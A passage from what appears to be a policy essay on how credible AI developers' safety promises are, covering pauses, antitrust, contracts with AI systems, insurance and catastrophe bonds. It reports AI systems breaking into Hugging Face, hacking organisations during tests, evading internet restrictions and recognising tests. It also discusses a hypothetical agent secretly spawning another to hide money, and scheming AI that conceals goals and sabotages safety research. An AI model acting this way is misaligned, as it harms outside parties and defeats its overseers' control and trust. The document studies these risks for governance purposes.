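Because the scores measure disclosure, a zero may mean only that a company kept its security arrangements private, possibly for good reasons. A high score is also limited evidence that a company keeps costly promises. OpenAI scored highest even though, according to Fortune, it had failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it promised. Companies can meet most of the White House commitments by publishing information or doing research, and none of the commitments specifies when a company must stop developing a model. Strong security is one of the more expensive commitments,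 so the low security scores are a reason for concern, but they do not prove that companies neglected security.

### Delays that developers accepted in 2026

Developers also accepted some costly delays in 2026, although no law required them to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models.

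Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had stopped cybersecurity tests with outside firms and suspended its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error) for several weeks. Because the suspension covered only the riskier environments, it probably cost Anthropic less than OpenAI's broader pauses cost OpenAI.

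OpenAI made a more expensive decision on 28 September, when it stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

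Six days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available and expected to stay the best at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. OpenAI therefore gave up an early chance to retake the lead, although it could keep selling the previous version of Astra. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its share listing amid growing safety risks. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how investors received Anthropic's listing, so the delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI sacrificed something for safety.

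On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the cost of the delay. It grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and according to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If the delay set all future growth back by six weeks and revenue kept growing at the same rate, Anthropic would earn about 16% less in each later quarter than it would have without the delay, or about $2.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The true cost could be much smaller because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models, or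 larger if customers move to a competitor and never return.

Anthropic must also keep paying for computing during the delay. Its commitments for the year to September 2027 average about $8 billion every six weeks. Most of that money is not wasted, since the company can use the chips for other work, including safety research and serving customers.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. The delay is therefore only weak evidence that the company would accept one that investors opposed.

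Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times it has little choice. OpenAI may have had little choice about its August pause, because the public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the company acted before releasing the model.

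### Amodei's promise on listing day

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and made no exception for careless competitors. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, according to Yeni Şafak. It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow the pace of AI progress only if the whole industry does.

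These statements are compatible, because Anthropic could hold back a model whose safety it doubted, yet refuse to slow down merely because the industry was moving too fast. It made a similar distinction in September, having released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said his call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not the models it was selling.

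The listing-day promise therefore depends on what counts as "confidence", which Anthropic decides for itself. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that models may recognise tests, so its confidence could be mistaken. Neither document is a perfect guide to what the company will do, because lawyers write risk warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and a chief executive on listing day wants to reassure the public.

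Anthropic's conduct since then makes the promise somewhat more credible. Eleven days after making it, Amodei announced the six-week delay without waiting for competitors to do the same, and he said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. It would be a harder test if a competitor released a better model during the delay.

Amodei also said that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. More cash makes a delay easier to survive, but Anthropic's earlier history gives little reason to think that a richer developer makes firmer promises.

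### Whether asset limits explain these cases

Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it pledged to pause, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that it dropped the pledge in the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. If a shortage of assets had been the main problem, the pledge should have become firmer as the company's value grew about 95-fold. But many other things changed over those years, including the abilities of its models and the strength of its competitors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assets.

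Google has far more money than Anthropic had in early 2026, but its policy also lets it take competitors' conduct into account, and it too has faced a dispute about skipped evaluations. However, a $1 trillion disaster could exceed even Google's assets, so Shavell's model does not predict that Google would behave perfectly.

The strongest reason to doubt that developers' limited assets explain these cases is that breaking or changing the promises did not by itself injure anyone. A court was therefore unlikely to award damages, however much money the developer had. The developers mainly risked losing trust, staff and goodwill.

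Competition made the developers want to change course, and they were able to because they controlled their own policies. Anthropic rewrote its pledge, OpenAI broadened the meaning of its 20%, and xAI decided that its limit did not cover a coding model. But competition does not explain everything, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when its main rival had just moved ahead.

Asset limits could still have influenced these decisions indirectly. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would have less reason to follow a careless competitor, because the competitor's conduct would not reduce what it owed. But a disaster could already cost Anthropic's shareholders their entire $1.75 trillion investment. Even a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $17.5 billion, more than six times the estimated quarterly cost of the six-week delay. Shareholders who opposed a delay that would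 remove such a risk would probably be underestimating the danger or expecting to lose far more to a competitor.

The attack on Hugging Face is the case most like the accidents in Shavell's model, because an AI system harmed another company. But OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and could probably have paid for the damage many times over. Its assets would have limited what it paid only if the attack had been far more destructive.

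## Whether a developer able to walk away can bargain in good faith

The developers that loosened or reinterpreted their safety policies had mostly made those promises to no specific party. In a negotiation, the other side gives something up in return. A government may shelve a bill, or a rival may hold back its own model, and either would be worse off than before if the developer then walked away. People who doubt that a developer able to walk away can bargain in good faith may mean three different things.

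### Three meanings of good faith

In everyday speech, a company bargains in good faith if it intends to do what it says. Under American law, a company commits fraud if it makes a promise it already plans to break, but not if it merely changes its mind later.

American law also requires each party to a contract to perform and enforce it in good faith, so a developer could not legally sabotage a safety test on which its partner's payment depended. But this duty rarely overrides clear terms. If a contract lets a developer leave on 90 days' notice, the developer can normally do so just to make more money.

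American law imposes no general duty to negotiate in good faith, but companies can take one on by agreement. In 2006, the drug company SIGA agreed to negotiate a licence for its smallpox treatment with a partner, PharmAthene, in line with terms they had already sketched. When the drug's prospects improved, SIGA demanded far more. Delaware's highest court held in 2013 that SIGA had acted in bad faith and that PharmAthene could claim the profits it had lost. SIGA filed for bankruptcy the next year, before the court had settled the final amount. PharmAthene recovered its money, more than $200 million by 2016, because SIGA's business survived the bankruptcy.

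The remaining meaning of good faith is credibility, or having an incentive to perform. A developer can lack that incentive even if it is honest and obeys every legal duty. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. On that view, breaking a contract is not dishonourable if you pay in full, but a developer that cannot pay in full does not have that defence.

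### Bargaining over risk

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explained that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the most valuable arrangement whoever held the legal rights at the start. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $6 billion but carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion. The developer would hold the model back in either case. If the public had the right to forbid the release, the developer's $6 billion would not be enough to buy its consent. If the developer had the right to release the model, the public could pay it $8 billion not to.

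The second bargain works only if the developer can't take the $8 billion and release the model anyway. The public would need to be able to recover its money and its losses.

Limited assets can also block a release that would benefit everyone. Suppose the model would earn $12 billion, and the developer offers to compensate victims after any disaster. If victims could collect only $130 billion, the offer is worth $1.3 billion on average, far less than the average harm of $10 billion. The public should refuse, even though the profit could make both sides better off.

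The developer could solve this by paying the public $11 billion before the release. But it might not have the cash, and once it had paid, the payment would give it no reason to be careful. Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly. Billions of people cannot negotiate with a developer, so governments have to do it for them.

### Renegotiating after others have relied on a promise

A party that can reopen a bargain has more power once the other side has acted on it. In 1900, fishermen who had signed on in San Francisco stopped work when they reached Alaska and demanded roughly double the agreed pay. The salmon season was short and the company could not find replacements, so its manager agreed. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a federal appeals court held that the company did not owe the extra money, because the fishermen had promised nothing new in return.

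Economists call this tactic hold-up. The law protected the salmon company because it had a contract, and because it could get its fish first and argue about the money afterwards. Someone relying on a voluntary safety policy would have no contract to enforce and might need a safety test done before a court could rule.

### What it would take to secure a pause

Suppose a developer and a rival agree to stop training more powerful models for six months. The developer could take a large lead by breaking the agreement, which would be worth $300 billion to it. The contract sets damages at $400 billion, and there is an 80% chance that the rival detects a breach and enforces the contract. The developer would expect to pay $320 billion for a breach, more than it would gain, so it has reason to keep the agreement.

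If the rival could reach only $130 billion of the developer's assets, the expected penalty would fall to $104 billion. The developer would keep the promise only if a breach also cost it more than $196 billion in other ways, such as lost customers and staff.

| Reachable assets | Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty | Other losses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 80% | $320 billion | None |
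| $375 billion | 80% | $300 billion | None |
| $130 billion | 80% | $104 billion | $196 billion |
| $130 billion | 100% | $130 billion | $170 billion |

Perfect enforcement would close only a small part of the gap. Raising the agreed damages would not help, since the developer cannot pay even the current amount. American courts also refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above any reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, so the rival might not be able to claim even $400 billion.

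The limit on assets also strengthens the developer's bargaining position in renegotiation. A rival that expected to recover $104 billion in court would probably accept $110 billion to end the pause early. The developer could make that offer openly and honestly and still come out $190 billion ahead, but the pause would end.

### Promises to governments

A developer may make a voluntary promise in the hope of avoiding a law, and a government may drop a law because of such a promise even if the developer did not intend this. On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. By the start of December, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

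Suppose a promise costs a developer $3 billion a year, while the law it replaced would have cost $5 billion a year. If the government could pass the law as soon as the developer broke the promise, the developer would keep the promise to save $2 billion a year. But if passing the law takes three years, the developer can save $9 billion in that time by breaking the promise at once. Ignoring interest, the law's extra cost would take another four and a half years to cancel that gain. A developer that expects the AI race to be over by then would break the promise.

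A developer able to walk away from its promise would more probably ask to weaken it. If it offered to do a third of what it had agreed, officials facing three years with no protection would be tempted to accept. Officials who can legislate quickly have a stronger bargaining position, so a government that keeps a bill ready to pass can rely on voluntary promises more safely than one that has given up on legislation.

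The chemical industry offers a discouraging precedent. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no explicit penalties for members that did badly. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental record more slowly than non-members.

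Some developers now ask governments to bind them, which a company trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. Amodei wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He wants authorities to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for carelessness, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, according to thezvi.

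David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reports. He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models could not. A rule that slows every developer also hurts the leading one least. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

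Amodei's support for legislation is reasonable evidence that he means what he says. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise that hurt its business on its own, because a law would bind its competitors too. Asking for a law is also easy while none is close to passing.

Governments would find it hard to check even a promise that a developer kept. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's article on the TechTrenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see the new one. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed this training by more than a month. The critic believes some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

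### Promises between rival developers

Developers may need government help to bargain with each other, even though a rival, unlike a government, can offer restraint in return. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government help with a global slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that developers wanted neutral, government-backed rules to verify that everyone had slowed down together.

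In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the same day, 12 September. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their plan, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

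None of these statements is an enforceable contract, but the September ones have already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. The complaint cites Amodei's statement that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

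Developers face more antitrust risk as their promise to pause gets firmer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the competitors' reasons. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because they have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. The risk falls between these two if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and decides when to pause.

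Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a developer would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

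Courts will not normally order a company to carry out an agreement that violates antitrust law, or to pay damages for abandoning it. If a court found the $300 billion pause illegal, the expected penalty for breaking it would be zero, even if the developer could pay $400 billion. The developer's other losses from breaking it would have to cover the full $300 billion. A law that required every developer to pause would remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

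Smaller forms of cooperation need less security, because a developer would usually gain far less by withdrawing from a joint safety test than by breaking a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses forms such as joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, which can still raise antitrust concerns.

Advanced AI could make agreements between rivals harder to enforce. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe imagines two developers that agree to follow common safety standards and to share the profits from AI able to do most human work. One developer builds an AI agent whose goal is to make the developer's shareholders rich. The agent secretly creates a second agent, which earns money and sends it to the shareholders. Because the money never passes through the company, the other developer could not easily collect it even if it discovered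 the scheme. It might also fear that the agent would corrupt any court case that followed. Foreseeing these risks, the other developer would probably refuse the deal.

In the pause example, if agents moved $100 billion of the $130 billion out of reach, the expected penalty would fall from $104 billion to $24 billion. Courts can take back money that a debtor hides from its creditors, but someone has to trace it first. So a partner must consider what the developer will own when the partner tries to collect, as well as what it owns at signing.

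O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI agents designed to obey the law, let a neutral party inspect the agents confidentially, and tell the agents that the agreement binds them too. He admits these measures would not be foolproof. His example also assumes agents far more capable of hiding money than any developer has publicly described. But the worry applies even when managers are honest, since an agent might break the law to reach a goal they had set innocently.

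### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers fear that an AI system could acquire and hide goals its developer did not intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such a system to cooperate while it is still too weak to seize power. The system might reveal its hidden goals, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests.

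The proposal draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who gave three possible reasons why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off: they hide information from each other, they want something they cannot divide, or they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement. Redwood Research considers the lack of credible human promises the main obstacle to deals with AI systems. A larger payment can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick.

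An AI system cannot sue, so Nardo, building on a discussion with Gabriel Weil, suggests using human intermediaries. The developer would sign contracts with several people whom the AI system trusts. Each would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the developer. The developer would pay each of them if the system behaved as agreed and its plans for the money were acceptable. The intermediaries would promise to spend the money as the system asked. That promise would not be legally enforceable, but the intermediaries could sue the developer if it failed to pay them.

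A developer could still avoid paying in full by outlasting an intermediary in a legal dispute. Suppose it owes the intermediary $10 million but spends years fighting the claim. The intermediary might run out of money or quietly settle for $2 million. Even if it spent the whole settlement as the AI system wished, it would deliver only a fifth of what the developer had promised. Using many intermediaries in several countries would make this harder, because the developer would have to defeat or settle with each of them. But it would not help if the developer went bankrupt, since all the intermediaries would be unsecured creditors.

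A reader of Nardo's proposal suggested depositing the money with an escrow agent, a neutral third party who holds it until the conditions are met. This would protect the payment from the developer's later money troubles and remove the intermediaries' temptation to keep it. But the developer would have to find the money at the start.

Even a sound contract would achieve nothing if the AI system did not believe it. Developers control what their models read, and could show a model a forged contract. Nardo has no clever solution to this. He thinks letting the system use the internet freely would make deception harder, but would also make the system harder for its developer to monitor. Early payment would also help the system believe the offer, but might give money to a hostile system. Nardo would be happy to start small, for instance by giving $100 to a malaria charity at a model's request.

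Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. They accept that no contract could secure a general peace between people and AI systems, because a breach might leave nobody to sue. They hope to encourage peace through ordinary trade, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more deals would give both sides a reason to stay peaceful. The limit on a developer's assets would seldom matter for bargains of that size.

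### When an exit option does not defeat the bargain

Almost anyone who signs a contract can break it and pay damages, so the ability to walk away does not prove bad faith. A developer can also structure its promises so that breaking them costs more than keeping them.

Repeated dealing gives a developer reason to keep its promises when the parties expect to need each other for a long time and would quickly notice a breach. If sharing safety tests with its rivals is worth $2 billion a year to a developer, it has good reason not to cheat on a test to save $500 million. But the same relationship would not keep it from breaking a pause if doing so were worth $300 billion. Repeated dealing, like customers' trust, also stops deterring breaches when one side expects to win the race outright or to fail soon.

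A conditional promise, such as "we will pause if you do", protects a developer from pausing alone. It can also deter a breach, because the others will resume training if one developer cheats. It works only if the condition is realistic and each side can see what the others are doing. If a developer promises to pause only if four rivals do, and each has an independent 80% chance of pausing, there is only a 41% chance that it will have to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses a promise that depends on every rival as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism is too strong if the rivals are few and a law binds them all, but fair if one of them refuses to negotiate.

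Staged performance divides a large promise into smaller ones. Suppose the $300 billion gain from breaking the six-month pause builds up evenly, at $50 billion a month. If inspectors check every month and the rival resumes training as soon as they find a breach, the developer can gain only about $50 billion by cheating, which is less than the expected penalty of $104 billion. Checking every two months would still be enough, but barely, since the gain would be about $100 billion. Checking every three months would let the developer gain $150 billion. Staging fails if a single month of secret training could produce a decisive lead, or if the inspectors cannot detect the training.

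A deposit helps when the developer might otherwise be unable to pay. Someone independent must hold the money where other creditors cannot reach it and decide whether the developer has forfeited it. The rival should not decide, because it would profit by alleging a breach. With monthly checks, a deposit of $65 billion, a little over a quarter of Anthropic's cash, would be enough on its own, since an 80% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $52 billion.

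A deposit also helps reveal a developer's intentions. If a developer values the use of its money at 5% a year, tying up $65 billion for six months costs it about $1.6 billion. A developer that plans to keep the pause loses only that amount, while one that plans to break it expects to lose $52 billion more. But refusing to pay a deposit would not prove bad faith, because an honest developer might need the cash for its computing bills.

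## Compulsory insurance and bonds

A rival can only ask a developer for a deposit, but a legislature could forbid companies to train or release frontier models until they had bought insurance, posted a bond or set money aside. Lawyers call these arrangements financial security. Supporters argue that they make safety promises credible by committing money before anything goes wrong. Their effect depends largely on what triggers payment. Insurance pays out when a model does harm, but a developer can break many of its promises without harming anyone.

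### What insurance adds for victims

In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster at Anthropic, victims would collect $128 billion of the company's $230 billion in cash because they would have to share it with suppliers. A $20 billion liability policy would raise that to about $145 billion, since an insurer normally pays victims and not the company's other creditors. If the law instead made Anthropic hold an extra $20 billion in cash, victims would collect only about $139 billion, because suppliers would take part of the extra money.

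Economists disagree about whether insurance or asset requirements would make companies more careful. Trout reads the theory as suggesting that asset requirements might work better where a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance where it mainly controls how bad the accident would be, but AI developers control both.

A liability policy covers only what the developer legally owes. Insurance therefore probably won't make companies bear the cost of their accidents unless the law also makes them liable, according to comments that the Institute for Law & AI (2025) published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. If a court found that a developer had taken reasonable care, the insurer would pay nothing, however large the policy.

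### How an insurer can restrain a developer

An insurer loses its own money when a customer has an accident, so it may do some of a regulator's work. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, require particular precautions or refuse to cover them. It can also set a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer must pay. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites that institute as a precedent in arguing for compulsory insurance in AI.

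Insurance can also make companies less careful, because a company has less reason to prevent a loss that its insurer will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. Without insurance, halving that chance is worth $10 million to the developer. With insurance at a fixed premium, it is worth nothing under full cover and $1 million with a $200 million deductible. The developer will therefore take less care unless the insurer rewards or requires it.

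Moral hazard matters less for a harm that would bankrupt the company anyway. If a developer with $100 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, it loses everything with or without a $2 billion policy, so the policy gives it no new reason to be careless. Trout finds a similar pattern in studies of pollution insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have led companies to pollute more, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

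Premiums alone would not persuade that developer to buy the $2 billion precaution in the earlier example, which cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would lower the fair premium for a $2 billion policy from $20 million to $10 million. The developer would also save an average of $500 million in damages, but the precaution would still cost almost four times what it saved. The precaution would pay for itself only if the law required about $300 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $100 billion. Private insurers could not supply that much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that even catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain them.

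The power to refuse cover is much stronger. If the developer could not legally release its model without a policy, a refusal would cost it the $4 billion the model would earn, so it would buy the precaution. But insisting on the precaution would reduce the insurer's average claims by only $10 million. The insurer's loss is capped at $2 billion, so, like Shavell's firm, it has too little incentive to insist. And if a competing insurer offered to drop the demand, the developer could switch.

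### Trout's proposed mandate

Under Trout's 2025 framework, an insurer can improve a company's incentives only to the extent that they were distorted before the company bought insurance, and only if the insurer works hard enough to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Frontier developers' incentives are clearly distorted by their race for market share, their shared reputation and their overconfidence. Trout doubts that insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard without a carefully designed mandate.

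Trout's mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Customers already punish developers for many of the faults that hurt them, and an insurer with thousands of small policies cannot afford to study each policyholder closely. If lawmakers instead required modest cover for many companies and many harms, Trout expects that insurers would compete for customers, learn the risk only from losses, and exclude catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The mandate would therefore forbid exclusions for risks such as biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure.

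Each policy would have to cover at least $2 billion. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. He expects insurers to charge 6–10% of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or at most 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The policy would pay for only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster, so victims would gain little from the money. The mandate is mainly meant to give each developer a well-informed supervisor.

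Trout would not let developers use pure captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive can satisfy a legal requirement cheaply, but it cannot overrule its parent or make rival developers cooperate on safety. Trout would also require insurers to hold a high financial-strength rating, so that they could not win business by charging too little for the risk.

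Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop selling cover much above $500 million. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers would insure each other, lend the mutual their engineers and share the savings from fewer accidents. If they would not form one, the government could compel insurers to offer cover together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. The nuclear industry uses both kinds of insurer. Either would probably be the only seller of AI catastrophe cover, so a developer could not escape its demands by switching insurers.

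A mutual would have a further reason to insist on precautions, because its members share a reputation. In the earlier example, one developer's disaster cost its four rivals $160 billion. Halving a 1% chance of that disaster is worth $800 million to the rivals and $500 million in avoided damages to the developer itself. A mutual acting for all five would therefore want any precaution that did this for less than about $1.3 billion. That is much more than the developer would pay on its own, but not enough to justify the $2 billion precaution to the mutual, even though it would prevent an average of $5 billion in harm to the public.

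Under a negligence rule, courts compare a developer with its industry, so a single insurer that covered every developer could reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. This is one reason *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) favors strict liability. The paper also proposes making the developer the only party that victims of an AI catastrophe could sue, as in the nuclear industry, and limiting how much it could owe.

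A mutual might also help with antitrust law. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that a federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, shields insurers from much of that law unless they organise a boycott. Developers might therefore face less legal risk if they set common safety conditions through a mutual than if they agreed on them directly. But a court would probably not extend the protection to a pause in training merely because the developers had written it into an insurance policy.

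### The lesson of cyber insurance

American officials once had similar hopes for insurance against hacking. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to identify the best defences and reward companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security, and that the same would happen with AI insurance.

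Cyber insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers also struggled to judge how well a customer had protected itself. Most relied on questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company used encryption but not whether it had set the encryption up properly. They based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security got little or no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder to assess, because few insurers have the expertise to examine a model and even developers disagree about which safeguards work.

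Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers sometimes reduced their customers' legal liability without reducing the danger. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer might discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, in case victims later used the record in court. Insurers then lost the information they needed to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports in advance, although they accept that regulators would face many of the same problems.

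Trout concedes the point about lawyers in his reply to them, and it is another reason he favours strict liability and compulsory disclosure. He is more optimistic about the rest. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require some basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Testers can also attack an AI model cheaply and repeatedly to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. These tests would give insurers data before any disaster, but the data is less useful if models behave well only because they recognise a test, as Anthropic has warned they may.

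Trout argues that even crude premiums could slow developers down, because companies that deploy more AI would pay more. A premium of $200 million a year would have only a weak effect on a company with Anthropic's revenue. The effect would matter only if the required cover, or insurers' estimate of the danger, were many times larger.

The two sides also disagree about insurers' record on pricing. In 2017, two major cyberattacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Premiums then jumped after a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Trout attributes the wave to the pandemic, which insurers had not foreseen. Schwarcz and Wolff date it from 2019, before the pandemic, which suggests that insurers had also misjudged the attackers. Insurers' profits show only that they charged enough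 in total, and they had excluded many catastrophes from their policies.

Trout has a better example in nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right, despite having very little data. Trout concludes that insurers can price a rare danger if they know they are covering it, but not one they have never considered, such as the September 11 attacks. To find such dangers in AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimate their probability and cost.

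The nuclear record is encouraging about price, but it is weaker evidence about AI than Trout suggests. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, while developers replace their models every few months. A criminal or hostile state may also cause an AI disaster deliberately, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. Insurance looks more useful against a developer's own accidents, such as a model escaping during a test, than against someone using a model to make a weapon.

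### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors pay up front and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue similar bonds and suggests that regulators could make them a condition of a licence.

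A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, so victims would not depend on the developer's solvency or share the money with its suppliers. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand 10–14% interest because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. The market might later reach $3 billion to $5 billion, but that would still cover at most 0.5% of a $1 trillion disaster.

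The proposal would also charge developers more if an independent index rated their safety practices poorly. The incentive would be very small at first. If the safest developer paid 10% a year and the riskiest 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar link between risk and interest for the less extreme harms of today's AI systems.

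The disaster that releases the money would be hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, would be faster but might not correspond to real harm. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow until a court confirms that the developer is liable. Investors may also demand more interest than the proposal assumes, because an AI disaster would probably cut the value of their technology shares at the same time.

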